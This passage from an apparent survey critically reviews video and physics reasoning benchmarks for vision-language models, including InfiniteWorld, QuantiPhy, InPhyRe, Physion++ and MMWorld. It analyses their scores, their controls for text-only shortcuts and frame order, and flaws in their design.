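Viewers can't work out the answers to some what-if questions. Ates et al. and Ferrara removed such cases from their simulated tests, and annotators of real footage usually avoid them. PhysVista deliberately includes some, along with questions about quantities that a clip can't reveal, such as friction. GPT-5.2 scored 76.1% on this group, compared with 60.0% for GPT-6 Sol and 56.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. The older model may be better at recognising what it can't know, or it may just decline to give a definite answer more often. For questions with an uncertain outcome, the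 right option is always "indeterminate", so a model that always chose it would get them all right.

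## Changing the physics to separate what is seen from what is expected

Both clips of the glass obey ordinary physics. A model that judges the glass's speed and assumes a normal table gets both right without checking how slippery the table is. That assumption is a physical prior, an expectation about ordinary physics that the model has before it looks at the scene. In most clips the prior and the visible motion lead to the same answer, so a right answer doesn't show which one the model used.

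A third filming could separate them. Suppose the slow glass slides over a thin film of oil, which lowers the friction coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05. The hand again meets the glass at 0.3 metres per second, 5 cm short of the point where it would tip over. By the formula v²/(2μg), the glass would now need 9 cm to stop instead of 2 cm, so it would tip over. The only visible sign of the oil is that the glass loses about 0.5 metres per second of speed every second instead of 2. A model would therefore change its answer only if it follows the motion instead of relying on its prior.

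Some researchers use a simulator to contradict a model's expectations, by making gravity point upwards or a ball bounce higher each time. Others leave a real video unchanged and state a false object size in the question. In both cases, a model that relies on its prior will reach a different answer from one that uses the material it is given.

### Six altered factors and five versions of the input

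InfiniteWorld, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, has 15,229 questions about 3,382 simulated clips. Some clips have ordinary physics, which the benchmark calls Earth-normal. The rest change one or two of six factors:

- the direction of gravity
- the strength of gravity
- friction
- restitution, the speed at which an object leaves a collision divided by the speed at which it arrived
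- air dissipation, a drag that grows with speed
- chiral deflection, a sideways push that depends on which way the object is moving

| Task | Questions | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Law identification | 6,764 | Which factor differs from normal Earth physics, if any |
| Temporal reasoning | 3,024 | Whether an object is higher or lower at one time than at another |
| Analytic counterfactual comparison | 2,715 | How the height or distance compares with what ordinary physics would give |
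| Law induction | 1,496 | Whether a third clip has the same altered physics as the first two |
| Parameter estimation | 1,230 | A number, such as the ratio of one bounce's height to the last |

Every question comes in five versions with the same wording, options and answer. One has only the text. Two show 12 frames from the simulator, in order or shuffled. The other two show the same moments after a video generator has redrawn the clip from its depth map, again in order or shuffled. Three differences summarise the results. Two are familiar: the visual gain, here the score with ordered simulator frames minus the text-only score, and the order effect, which is the order gain under another name. The third is new. If S is the average score in per cent for a version:

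rendering gap = S(simulator, ordered) − S(redrawn, ordered)

It measures how far a score depends on the look of the simulator's graphics.

| Model | Text only | Ordered | Shuffled | Redrawn, ordered | Visual gain | Order effect | Rendering gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.65 | 55.90 | 43.75 | 47.84 | 19.25 | 12.15 | 8.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.41 | 47.54 | 45.35 | 42.68 | 14.13 | 2.19 | 4.86 |
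| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.12 | 44.84 | 35.38 | 38.56 | 11.72 | 9.46 | 6.28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.48 | 43.15 | 41.41 | 40.61 | 6.66 | 1.74 | 2.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.93 | 27.68 | 27.26 | 29.55 | −3.25 | 0.42 | −1.87 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gains the most from the frames, and shuffling them removes nearly two thirds of that gain. Qwen3-VL-32B also gains a good deal but keeps most of it when the frames are shuffled, so it probably relies more on where objects are than on how they move. The comparison between developers is uneven because the OpenAI models could use up to 16,000 tokens per answer and the others up to 256.

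The overall score combines tasks of very different quality. Zhang and colleagues looked for simple rules that use only the text of the questions. Always answering "about the same height" scores 47.1% on temporal reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 46.5% with ordered frames. Using three fixed numbers as answers scores 58.4% on parameter estimation, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 51.6%. They chose these rules after seeing the answers, so the figures are an upper limit on what such rules could score. Even so, results on these two tasks are weak evidence of a model's visual ability.

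The counterfactual task has a different weakness. Its answers come from textbook formulas for free fall and stopping distance, not from re-running the scene under ordinary gravity, so they leave out any collisions that would have followed. GPT-5.6 Sol's result doesn't depend on the counterfactual and temporal questions, because without them its visual gain is 21.6 points and its order effect is 11.3.

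### How often a model answers that nothing has changed

A visual gain shows that the frames helped, but not what the model does when they conflict with its prior. Law identification is the best test of this, because one of its four options is always that the physics matches normal Earth physics. The Earth-normal error rate is the share of questions about altered clips on which the model picks that option. Accuracy alone doesn't separate this mistake from noticing a change but naming the wrong factor.

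The table gives both figures for altered clips. The last column shows the share of ordinary clips on which the model correctly answers that nothing has changed, calculated from the published scores and question counts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | "Nothing changed", text only | "Nothing changed", with frames | Right factor, with frames | Ordinary clips right, with frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
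| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.8 | 63.7 | 21.3 | 91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.4 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 63 |
| Gemma4-12B | 39.4 | 33.2 | 26.1 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.4 | 20.9 | 33.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.3 | 10.1 | 59.1 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8 | 4.6 | 52.9 | 14 |

Qwen3.8-27B seems to rely on its prior more than on the clip. It gets 91% of the ordinary clips right but misses the change in nearly two thirds of the altered ones. It keeps choosing the expected answer when that option moves to another position, so it isn't simply favouring an option number.

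A low error rate can be misleading, however. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest error rate even when shown no frames, because it nearly always answers that something has changed, so it gets only 14% of the ordinary clips right. GPT-5.6 Sol reports a change, or fails to answer, on 63% of the ordinary clips.

GPT-5.6 Sol answers "nothing changed" on 37% of ordinary clips and 10% of altered ones, and Qwen3.8-27B does so on 91% and 64%. The difference is 27 points for both, so by this measure they tell altered clips from ordinary ones about equally well. However, Qwen3.8-27B has a much higher threshold for reporting a change. When it does report one, it names the right factor about 59% of the time, against 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may be reporting only the most obvious changes, which would inflate this figure. Still, some of the apparent failure to notice altered physics is a bias toward answering "nothing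 changed".

Recognising the kind of change is easier than judging its size. In the law induction task, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 86% of the clips that matched the two reference clips and rejected 86% of the clips with ordinary physics. It rejected only 32% of the clips in which the same factor was altered by a different amount. Some of those errors may be excusable, because the actual strength of at least one factor also varies a little with the layout of the scene.

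### A true video with a false scale

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, leave the video alone and change the text. Their benchmark has 3,355 questions about 569 short clips, and the answers are numbers. Each question states one physical quantity, such as the length of a car, and asks for another, such as its speed. The video supplies everything in pixels, so the stated quantity fixes the scale:

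γ = stated size in metres / size in pixels

Any other size, speed or acceleration along the same direction equals its value in pixels multiplied by γ. If objects in a clip also move towards or away from the camera, the question includes some distances as well.

A number is rarely exactly right, so the benchmark uses mean relative accuracy. For an answer ŷ and a true value y:

MRA = (1/10) × the number of θ in {0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, 0.95} for which |ŷ − y| / |y| < 1 − θ

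An answer less than 5% off passes all ten thresholds and scores 1. An answer 26% off passes seven and scores 0.7, and one at least 90% off scores 0. Across the whole benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.1, averaged 53.1 out of 100 and people averaged 55.6.

For the false-scale test, Li and colleagues took 161 questions about movement parallel to the picture and multiplied the stated quantity by each of ten factors between 0.001 and 700, leaving the video and the question unchanged. The correct answer changes by the same factor, so a model that measures in pixels and then applies the scale should do as well as before.

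The supplement to the conference version, *QuantiPhy* (2026), has a worked example with a yellow car that is 135 pixels long and 58 pixels wide. If its length is 5.67 metres, the scale γ is 0.042 metres per pixel, so the width is 2.44 metres. If the question gives the length as 5,670 metres, γ is 42 metres per pixel and the width is about 2,440 metres. GPT-5.1 answered as follows.

| Stated length | Video | Asked for | GPT-5.1's answer | True value | Score |
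|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.67 m | Yes | Width | 2.436 m | 2.43 m | 1 |
| 5.67 m | Yes | Speed | 5.2 m/s | 5.07 m/s | 1 |
| 5,670 m | Yes | Width | 2,268 m | 2,430 m | 0.9 |
| 5,670 m | Yes | Speed | 9,655 m/s | 5,070 m/s | 0 |
| 5.67 m | No | Width | 1.8 m | 2.43 m | 0.7 |
| 5.67 m | No | Speed | 12 m/s | 5.07 m/s | 0 |

The width of 2,268 metres is exactly 0.4 times the stated length, and the model's reasoning notes include a typical car's width-to-length ratio. The model used the false length but took the car's proportions from memory instead of from the picture, which shows a ratio of 0.43. The nearly correct answer therefore depended little on the video.

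Li and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 80% for most models and by 70% for the strongest, but their table shows smaller drops. GPT-5.1 went from 56.1 to 15.4, a drop of 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.9 to 29.9, a drop of 51%. Across the 21 models, the drops ranged from 13% to 77%, with a median of about 50%.

They conclude that the answers stay close to real-world magnitudes whatever the question states, which is too strong, because the models must have applied the false scale at least some of the time. A model that always gave the exact answer for the true scale would average 1 out of 100, since it would be 80% off when the factor is 5, which scores 0.1, and would score 0 for the other nine factors. The weakest of the 21 models scored 8.4, and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 34.0.

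Poor measurement probably explains part of the drop. A model can make up for misreading the pixels by using what it knows about the size and speed of cars, but only when the scale is true. When Li and colleagues guided the models through the calculation step by step, from pixels to scale to answer, most did worse, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 27.7. Li and colleagues suggest that many models can't do the intermediate measurements reliably.

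Results without the video support the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 scored 39.0 from the text alone, and GPT-5 scored 50.8, well above the 34.2 it got with the video. Because the text includes a true measurement of something in the scene, a model can often use general knowledge to estimate the rest closely.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The NeurIPS 2026 competition, QuantiPhy (2026), ranked its entries on the original questions, so it didn't repeat the false-scale test.

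### Learning an altered rule from examples

A model might also do better if it first saw examples of the strange physics. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with simulated collisions. The model gets up to three example clips, each with a question and its answer. It then gets the first frame of a scene from the same world, a description of the collision about to happen, and four options for the outcome.

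There are seven kinds of scene. In one, a moving object hits another of equal mass and keeps moving at the same speed, whereas under ordinary physics it would stop. In three others, objects start to spin after a head-on collision, speed up sideways as they hit a wall, or take on the appearance of whatever they hit. In two more, a strange rule applies only to red objects. In the last, a large but light object bounces off a small heavy one, which looks odd but follows ordinary physics.

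Several open models that seemed to learn the rules well were picking up the pattern from the written answers and made little use of the example videos. Qwen2-VL scored above 90% on nearly all the scenes after three examples. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated clips and kept the questions and answers, accuracy changed by less than one point in 86.8% of model-scene combinations.

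Another control removed the written questions and answers, and accuracy fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because each example still included a randomly chosen option to show the reply format, and a model that copies its examples would copy those random options too.

The commercial models sometimes answered as if ordinary physics still applied, even after seeing two examples with answers. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 74% on the ordinary collision between equal masses but 5% on the altered one, where guessing would score 25%. A score that far below chance means the model favoured a wrong option, most likely the ordinary outcome. Gemini 2 Flash scored 71% on the same altered collision and 98% on the wall, but only 11% when red objects could pass through others.

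Several models did better on the spinning objects than on ordinary collisions, but Sreekumar and Boddeti attribute this to a mistaken belief about rotation that happened to match the altered rule. The scene that breaks no physical law was among the hardest for the open models. Its questions state which object is heavier but not by how much, so the model has to learn from the examples that the difference is large. Models may fail there because they simply assume that bigger objects are heavier.

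### Ordinary physics with a hidden property

A test can make appearances misleading without changing any physical law. The original Physion benchmark shows a realistic simulated clip and asks whether one object will touch another. Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldBench* that this kind of yes-or-no answer gives developers little guidance.

*Physion++* (2023) keeps the contact question but makes the answer depend on one of four mechanical properties, such as mass or friction, that a viewer can't judge from a still picture. Two blocks may look alike although one is much heavier, so expectations based on appearance don't help. The viewer has to learn the difference from how the blocks move and collide before predicting what comes next.

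Every video model fell short of people on all four properties, and none reliably inferred the property and used it. Models that received the hidden properties directly, along with the scene in three dimensions, did better. The video models may therefore have struggled to work out the properties, though the three-dimensional input may have helped just as much. These were networks trained to predict physical events, so the result is weak evidence about today's VLMs. Hidden properties still seem to limit newer systems, though, since PhysMind made only a small gain on this benchmark.

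### When trusting ordinary physics is a mistake

Ordinary physics is nearly always the right assumption, so a model that leans towards it may be showing good judgement. The usual rule for weighing evidence makes this precise:

odds that the physics is altered, given the clip = odds beforehand × P(clip | altered) / P(clip | ordinary)

Suppose one clip in 1,000 has altered physics, and a given clip is 100 times more likely under altered physics than under ordinary physics. The odds are still about ten to one that nothing has changed. In InfiniteWorld, 65% of the law identification questions are about altered clips. The model has no access to that figure, though the question hints that altered physics is likely by asking which aspect of physics behaves differently.

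Some of the clips are also ambiguous. The model gets 12 frames without timestamps, and a falling object covers a distance of ½gt². Halving gravity and spacing the frames 1.41 times further apart in time leaves every frame unchanged. Weak gravity can therefore look like slow motion unless something else in the scene shows how much time passes between frames.

Other changes, such as making an object fall upwards, can't be explained by any choice of timing. Bounce heights don't depend on timing either, because the ratio of each bounce's height to the previous one is the square of the coefficient of restitution. In one InfiniteWorld clip that ratio is 1.69, so the ball leaves the floor at 1.3 times the speed at which it arrived and rises higher with each bounce.

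Ambiguity can't account for all of Qwen3.8-27B's errors. For every group of factors, it often answered that nothing had changed, including in clips with two alterations. Given the same frames, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right factor in 59% of the altered clips, while a model that always reported a change and guessed among the other three options would get 33%. The frames must therefore contain usable evidence in many of the clips that Qwen3.8-27B called normal. The 64% error rate is best read as an upper limit on how often the model was wrong to trust its prior. The objection doesn't apply to the visual gain or the order effect, because both compare a model with itself on the same questions.

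One example from the QuantiPhy supplement holds up even better, although Li and colleagues picked it by hand. A simulated basketball in a realistic indoor court falls with an acceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared. The question states the ball's true diameter, so it contains nothing absurd. GPT-5.1 gave the acceleration as 9.8, which could be reasonable if it took the clip for slow motion. But it also gave the ball's speed at 1.5 seconds as 14.7 metres per second, and the true value was 1.03. At 9.8, a ball dropped from rest would have to fall 11 metres to reach that speed, more than three times the height of a basketball hoop.

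Sreekumar and Boddeti respond to the objection that their scenes are unrealistic by saying that they want to measure adaptability, not usefulness in impossible worlds. Their examples also show the model the altered rule at work, which gives it less reason to trust ordinary physics. Such trust is therefore a weak defense of GPT-4.1 Mini's 5% score. The high scores, however, are in doubt because the models could reach them by copying text.

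The false-scale test is the weakest. One question gives a car's length as 5,670 metres, which a person would usually take for a typo. The prompt demands only a number, even from a model that is unsure, so the model can't point out the problem. The project's own accounts disagree about what a good answer would be. The paper faults GPT-5.1 for abandoning the stated length, while on the project's website Li and colleagues fault it for accepting the length without noticing that it was impossible. Stanford HAI's *AI Can’t Do Physics Well* (2026) argues that a person might simply scale everything up, but the published results include no human scores for the altered questions.

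Some of the factors are plausible, though. Multiplying the car's length by 0.01 makes it 5.67 cm, an ordinary size for a toy. A clip of a toy car can look much like a clip of a real one, so a model has no good reason to ignore that length. The published scores average all ten factors. Scoring the plausible ones separately would show how much of the drop comes from models failing to use plausible measurements and how much from models rejecting impossible ones.

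## MMWorld: seven disciplines and seven kinds of question

Most of the tests so far isolate one ability, such as following a hidden ball or re-running a collision. MMWorld covers seven disciplines and seven kinds of question. Its videos show gymnasts, stock charts, chemistry experiments, furniture assembly and video games, and its questions involve what-if reasoning, prediction, timing and specialist knowledge.

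He, Feng and colleagues (2025) built *MMWorld* to test how far models have a "world model", an understanding of how things work that goes beyond what is on screen. They follow the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who says a world model should estimate facts that perception does not supply and predict plausible future states, so they included explanation, what-if and prediction questions. They covered many disciplines because real events follow the rules of many fields, from physics to business.

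In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, a world model usually predicts the state that follows an action. Xuehai He and colleagues note that they use the term more broadly, and that MMWorld is not a sufficient test of a world model. A 2024 version of the paper (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had "World Model Evaluation" in its title. The team changed this to "Video Understanding Evaluation" for the 2025 version, and the new wording fits the contents better.

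### Human-written and generated questions

MMWorld has 1,910 videos and 6,627 multiple-choice questions in seven disciplines and 69 subdisciplines, such as robotics, trading and agriculture. They form three sets.

| Set | Videos | Questions | Average length | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 417 | 1,559 | 102 s | Human annotators |
| Synthetic, audio | 746 | 2,969 | 103 s | GPT-4V, from the sound only |
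| Synthetic, visual | 747 | 2,099 | 116 s | GPT-4V, from the pictures only |

All the published headline scores come from the main set. Most of its videos are from YouTube, and the rest come from existing collections of sports clips, furniture assembly, robot tasks and first-person video. Annotators watched each video and wrote the questions, answers and options, and at least two researchers checked each item.

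To collect videos for the synthetic sets, a program generated search terms for each subdiscipline and found matching videos. It then picked ten frames from each video and transcribed the speech. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that reads images, wrote questions from either the frames or the transcript, so testers can separately measure how well a model understands images and speech.

General knowledge helps much more with some of the generated questions than with others. One is about what, according to the speaker, happens to a cell that loses its nucleus, and it could be answered from a biology textbook. Another is about what can happen to a player who takes a particular drink in a video-game nightclub on a stormy night. Few people would guess the answer, which is that the player may wake up on a mountain and see a UFO.

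### The seven kinds

The table lists the kinds that He and colleagues define, each with a question from MMWorld that fits the definition.

| Kind | What it tests | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The logic or purpose behind something in the video | How does a spinning girl change her speed? | By stretching out or pulling in her arms and legs |
| Counterfactual thinking | Alternative outcomes | What if the man had skipped this step of assembling a table? | The top would be upside down and the legs would not fit |
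| Future prediction | What comes next | What happens next to a price that is below both lines on a chart? | It goes down |
| Domain expertise | Knowledge of a field | What do the two lines on the stock chart represent? | Average prices over the last 20 and 50 days |
| Temporal understanding | Order and change over time | What went into the milk first? | Cocoa powder |
| Attribution understanding | Cause and effect, and also counting | How many animals appear? | Two |
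| Procedure understanding | Tasks with several steps | What process does the video show? | Making coins |

The attribution kind combines two very different abilities, so a high score on it may reflect counting rather than a grasp of causes.

The published scores for each kind of question are consistent with a main set that has 170 counterfactual questions (10.9%), 137 prediction questions (8.8%) and 119 temporal questions (7.6%), for a total of 426 (27%). They are also consistent with 280 domain questions and 85 attribution questions, which would leave 768, about half the set, for explanation and procedure. A chart in the paper gives the largest kind a share of only 22.1%, perhaps because the chart counts every label a question has.

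Many of the what-if and prediction questions depend little on the details of the clip. In one video someone makes a cheesecake, and the question is what will probably happen to it afterwards, with the answer that someone will eat it. Another question is how the period of a pendulum would change if the professor riding on the ball sat up straight. The answer follows from the physics of pendulums once a viewer knows how he was sitting before.

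Other questions do require the motion in the video. In one, the video shows a system of four pulleys, and the model must work out how they move when the hands let go. The right answer is that two stay still and two move upwards. One model's answer was that all four would stay still because no force acts on them, which sounds reasonable but ignores what the video shows.

### Half the questions come from one discipline

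The 2024 tests covered 15 models. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, scored highest, at 62.54%, compared with 26.31% for guessing. GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro each received ten frames per video, about one for every ten seconds, and no sound. Video-LLaVA, the best of the open models, received eight frames.

The abstract of the 2024 version of *MMWorld* (He, Feng and colleagues) gives a lower figure for the best model, 52.3% for GPT-4V, although the results table in the same paper has GPT-4o ten points higher. The project website still shows this abstract above a leaderboard with GPT-4o at the top.

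GPT-4o's seven discipline scores average 73.6%, 11 points above its overall result, because the disciplines differ greatly in size. Their sizes can be worked out from the scores of single runs. For example, GPT-4o's first run scored 47.10% on Art & Sports, which is 365 of 775 questions, and 92.31% on Business, which is 132 of 143. The table below gives accuracy in percent.

| Discipline | Share of videos | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Video-LLaVA |
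|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art & Sports | 18.5% | 775 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Science | 20.4% | 225 | 73.8 | 59.9 | 66.5 | 62.8 | 56.3 |
| Business | 12.0% | 143 | 91.1 | 63.9 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 51.3 |
| Embodied Tasks | 12.0% | 143 | 62.9 | 31.0 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 63.2 |
| Health & Medicine | 12.0% | 96 | 83.3 | 54.5 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 32.6 |
| Tech & Engineering | 12.9% | 94 | 75.5 | 58.9 | 61.4 | 69.9 | 58.2 |
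| Games | 12.2% | 83 | 80.3 | 59.4 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| All questions | | 1,559 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 44.6 |
| Average of the seven | | | 73.6 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 49.5 |

Art & Sports has less than a fifth of the videos but half the questions, about ten per video compared with two or three elsewhere. GPT-4o got 47.9% of these right and 77.0% of the other 784, so its overall score is:

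(775 × 47.9 + 784 × 77.0) / 1,559 = 62.5

The weighting also changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes second when every question counts equally and fourth when every discipline does. Both weightings are valid, but weighting by discipline arguably better suits a benchmark advertised for its breadth. The guessing score of 26.31% is an average of the seven disciplines. Weighted by question, it is about 25.7%, which is the better comparison for the overall scores.

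The MMWorld paper highlights Video-LLaVA's win on Embodied Tasks, where people or robots handle objects, and attributes its strength there and on temporal questions to training on a lot of video. On Embodied Tasks, Video-LLaVA leads GPT-4o by 0.2 points, well under one question, and GPT-4V by 7.7 points, or 11 questions. The training may well have helped, but the model saw only eight frames of each clip, so it had little chance to follow fast movement.

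### What-if questions were among the easiest

The scores by kind, again in per cent, reverse the usual order of difficulty.

| Kind | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future prediction | 137 | 82.5 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Counterfactual thinking | 170 | 75.9 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 42.6 |
| Domain expertise | 280 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 47.9 |
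| Attribution understanding | 85 | 65.1 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 43.9 | 36.9 |
| Explanation | up to 768 | 56.7 | 51.9 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 42.5 |
| Temporal understanding | 119 | 40.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |

He and colleagues give no score for procedure questions.

On MMWorld, all four commercial models did better on prediction and counterfactual questions than on explanation questions, whereas models tested on CaST-Bench and PhysVista did worse on counterfactual questions than on most other kinds. MMWorld's prediction and counterfactual questions are probably easier, since the models tested on them are older than the ones that struggled on other benchmarks. The cheesecake and table examples fit this explanation, because a sensible guess about the world gives the right answer. Such guesses help less on temporal questions, where three of the four commercial models scored near chance.

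GPT-4o's 75.9% on counterfactual questions is therefore weak evidence that it could work out how a particular scene would have unfolded. It may have done so for some questions, but the test doesn't include versions of the scenes in which the expected answer is wrong.

### Scores below guessing

Four of the open models scored between 14.0% and 21.4%, below the guessing baseline. He et al. take this as a sign of how hard MMWorld is, but difficulty alone can't push a model below chance. To score 14%, a model must either favour wrong options or give replies that don't count as any option.

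The appendix compares two ways of getting an answer. In one, GPT-4V judges the model's reply against the question and options. In the other, labelled open-ended, the model answers freely and then matches its answer to one of the options. The comparison leaves out games and a few science questions, so its figures differ slightly from the main results.

| Model | Main result | GPT-4V judges the reply | Model matches its own answer |
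|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 15.0 | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| Video-LLaMA | 14.0 | 28.7 | 16.1 |
| LWM | 15.4 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| X-Instruct-BLIP | 21.4 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| ImageBind-LLM | 31.8 | 34.0 | 8.2 |
| Video-Chat | 40.1 | 39.6 | 22.9 |

Otter and Video-LLaMA, two of the four models below chance, rise above it under the other method. ImageBind-LLM falls from 34.0% to 8.2%. Neither method gives every model a higher score, and differences this large reflect how a model phrases its replies more than what it understood. Video-LLaMA's main result is close to its score when it matches its own answers, while those of Otter, ImageBind-LLM and Video-Chat are close to their scores with the judge. The main table may therefore mix the two methods.

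Video-LLaMA's low total also comes mostly from one discipline. It got 6.2% of the Art & Sports questions right. It got about 22% of the rest right, which is close to chance.

The judge seems fairly reliable. People checked 189 of its decisions and found nine mistakes, or 4.8%. When He and colleagues replaced it with Video-LLaVA, no model's score changed by more than about 3 points. The weak point is the step before the judge, where the model has to produce output that can count as an answer.

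### Difficulty set by three workers

MMWorld also compares models with people. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, answered each question. A question was "easy" if all three got it right, "medium" if two did, "hard" if one did and "expert" if none did. GPT-4V often answered "expert" questions correctly, including 80% of those in Business, and sometimes missed "easy" ones. The paper concludes that models and people have different skills.

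The labels are too noisy for that. The three groups of workers scored 33.2%, 37.7% and 34.8%, not far above guessing. The table shows how the questions would fall into the four groups if every question were equally hard.

| Label | Workers right | Everyone guesses among four options | Everyone has a 35% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1.6% | 4% |
| Medium | 2 | 14.1% | 24% |
| Hard | 1 | 42.2% | 44% |
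| Expert | 0 | 42.2% | 27% |

If three people guess on a four-option question, all three will miss it 42% of the time (0.75³). Even at the workers' actual average accuracy of about 35%, all three would miss more than a quarter of the questions by chance, which would put those questions in the "expert" group.

The problem is clearest in Art & Sports, which makes up half the benchmark. The workers scored 25.2%, 30.5% and 26.7% there, and guessing scores 25.0%, so the difficulty labels for these questions are close to random. GPT-4V's accuracy on them has no clear trend, at 26%, 36%, 39% and 32% from "easy" to "expert". In Business, where the workers did better than guessing, GPT-4V's accuracy fell steadily from 92% to 80%.

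The workers earned $0.20 per assignment for questions about videos that average 102 seconds, so some of them may not have watched closely. MMWorld also tested students on a subset of 75 videos. The students scored 43.8%, GPT-4V 48.8% and Gemini Pro 48.1%. MMWorld attributes the low human scores to the need for expert knowledge, which is plausible, but no experts took the test, so a well-informed viewer's likely score is unknown. MMWorld therefore lacks the high human score that supports the answer keys of GRIP-V and TimeBlind.

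### Frame order and missing sound

MMWorld includes one control for time. He and colleagues tested models on the temporal questions with the usual frames, with the same frames in scrambled order, and with a fifth of the frames.

| Model | Usual frames | Shuffled | A fifth of the frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 35.1 | 32.2 |
| Video-LLaVA | 34.5 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4V | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
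| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 24.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |

All 15 models did worse with shuffled frames and with fewer frames. MMWorld concludes that the models are sensitive to the order and number of frames, but the evidence is weak for most of them. GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro started at about the level of guessing, so they had no temporal ability to lose. GPT-4o's 5.8-point drop after shuffling is about seven questions out of 119. With a fifth of the frames, which would be two instead of ten, it kept nearly half its lead over guessing. Only Video-LLaVA had a large drop after shuffling, of 16 points.

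He et al. did not run the same control on the counterfactual, prediction or explanation questions. They argue that these questions need "implicit" temporal reasoning because a viewer has to follow a process to explain it. That is surely true of some questions, but without the control we can't tell how many.

Some questions need audio, and the annotators marked which ones. For example, the narrator gives the answer to the question about the two lines on the stock chart. One model replied that the lines marked support and resistance levels, which He and colleagues class as a failure to understand audio. GPT-4V received only ten still frames and no sound, so its score on such questions measures how well it guesses from the picture and from what it knows about the subject. Missing sound may also explain part of the low scores on Art & Sports, which includes music videos.

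### What the text gives away

Xuehai He and colleagues write that they made sure nobody could answer the questions correctly without the video, and that they used GPT-4o to check the questions for clarity and correctness. They don't report how well models do on the main set without the video. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't mention the requirement that questions need the video when it describes how the team wrote them, although the number of questions and the scores are the same in both versions. The requirement also seems inconsistent with the appendix, which has a separate label for questions that a model can answer from the question alone.

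The only blind result in the paper is for the synthetic audio questions. Gemini Pro received just the question and scored 24.45%, below the 32.44% the paper gives for random guessing. That baseline is probably wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, and chance variation over 2,969 questions could not plausibly raise that to 32%. Gemini Pro's score is close to 25%, which suggests that the text of the audio questions did not help it. This result is not evidence about the 1,559 questions behind the headline scores.

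Song and colleagues ran the missing test in their 2026 audit, using 300 of the human-written questions. The frontier scores come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, but the tables do not show which score belongs to which model.

| Input | Frontier model | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 77.8 | 53 |
| One frame | 83.5 | 67 |
| Captions of 32 frames | 80.8 | |
| 32 frames | 74.4 and 83.5 (two runs) | 68 |
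| 32 shuffled frames | | 75 |

A model given no video scored 77.8%, about 15 points more than the 62.5% GPT-4o scored with ten frames in 2024, two years earlier. The test without video used a smaller sample and different scoring, but the gap is well outside the sampling margin. A model can therefore score 62.5% without watching the videos. This doesn't show that GPT-4o answered from the text, because its successors know more and it might have done much worse without the frames.

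The frontier models scored as well with one frame as with 32, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored only one point higher with 32. Qwen3-VL-8B's higher score with shuffled frames is probably due to which questions it answered in that condition, since shuffling a video should not make it easier to understand. The 74.4% figure is probably too low for a similar reason. In another part of the audit, the score was 14% higher with shuffled frames than with ordered ones on the same questions, and it was 88% with 128 frames.

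Whether MMWorld breaks on text alone under the audit's 5-point rule depends on which 32-frame run is the reference. The text-only score beats the 74.4% run outright. With the 83.5% run as the reference, it misses the threshold by 0.7 points, but the single-frame score passes. MMWorld therefore breaks at the single-frame level at the latest, whichever run is used.

The video still helps. One model answered 285 questions with and without video, and adding 32 frames corrected 70 wrong answers but made 27 right answers wrong, a net gain of 15 points. Qwen3-VL-8B gained the same amount.

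Some questions also help a model answer others. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 42 points above guessing when it received each question with the eight most similar questions from the rest of MMWorld and their answers. More than half of the questions closely resemble another one in the benchmark, and by Song and colleagues' measure of variety, 200 MMWorld questions are equivalent to about 47 distinct ones. About 9% of the questions appear word for word in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, though their answers may not.

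Song and colleagues examined 47 of the errors that remained when the video was provided. Excluding those caused by the test procedure, 27 of the remaining 35 concerned reasoning or knowledge and only 3 concerned time. A newer model with a higher MMWorld score is therefore more likely to have learned facts than to have become better at following events.

MMWorld was designed to measure some of this, since its domain questions are meant to reward knowledge, but those questions make up only 18% of the main set. Even if the blind model got all of them right, it would need about 73% on the other kinds to reach 77.8% overall. Those other kinds include the explanation, prediction and what-if questions that He and colleagues wrote to test an understanding of events.

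## Subject knowledge in other multi-discipline video tests

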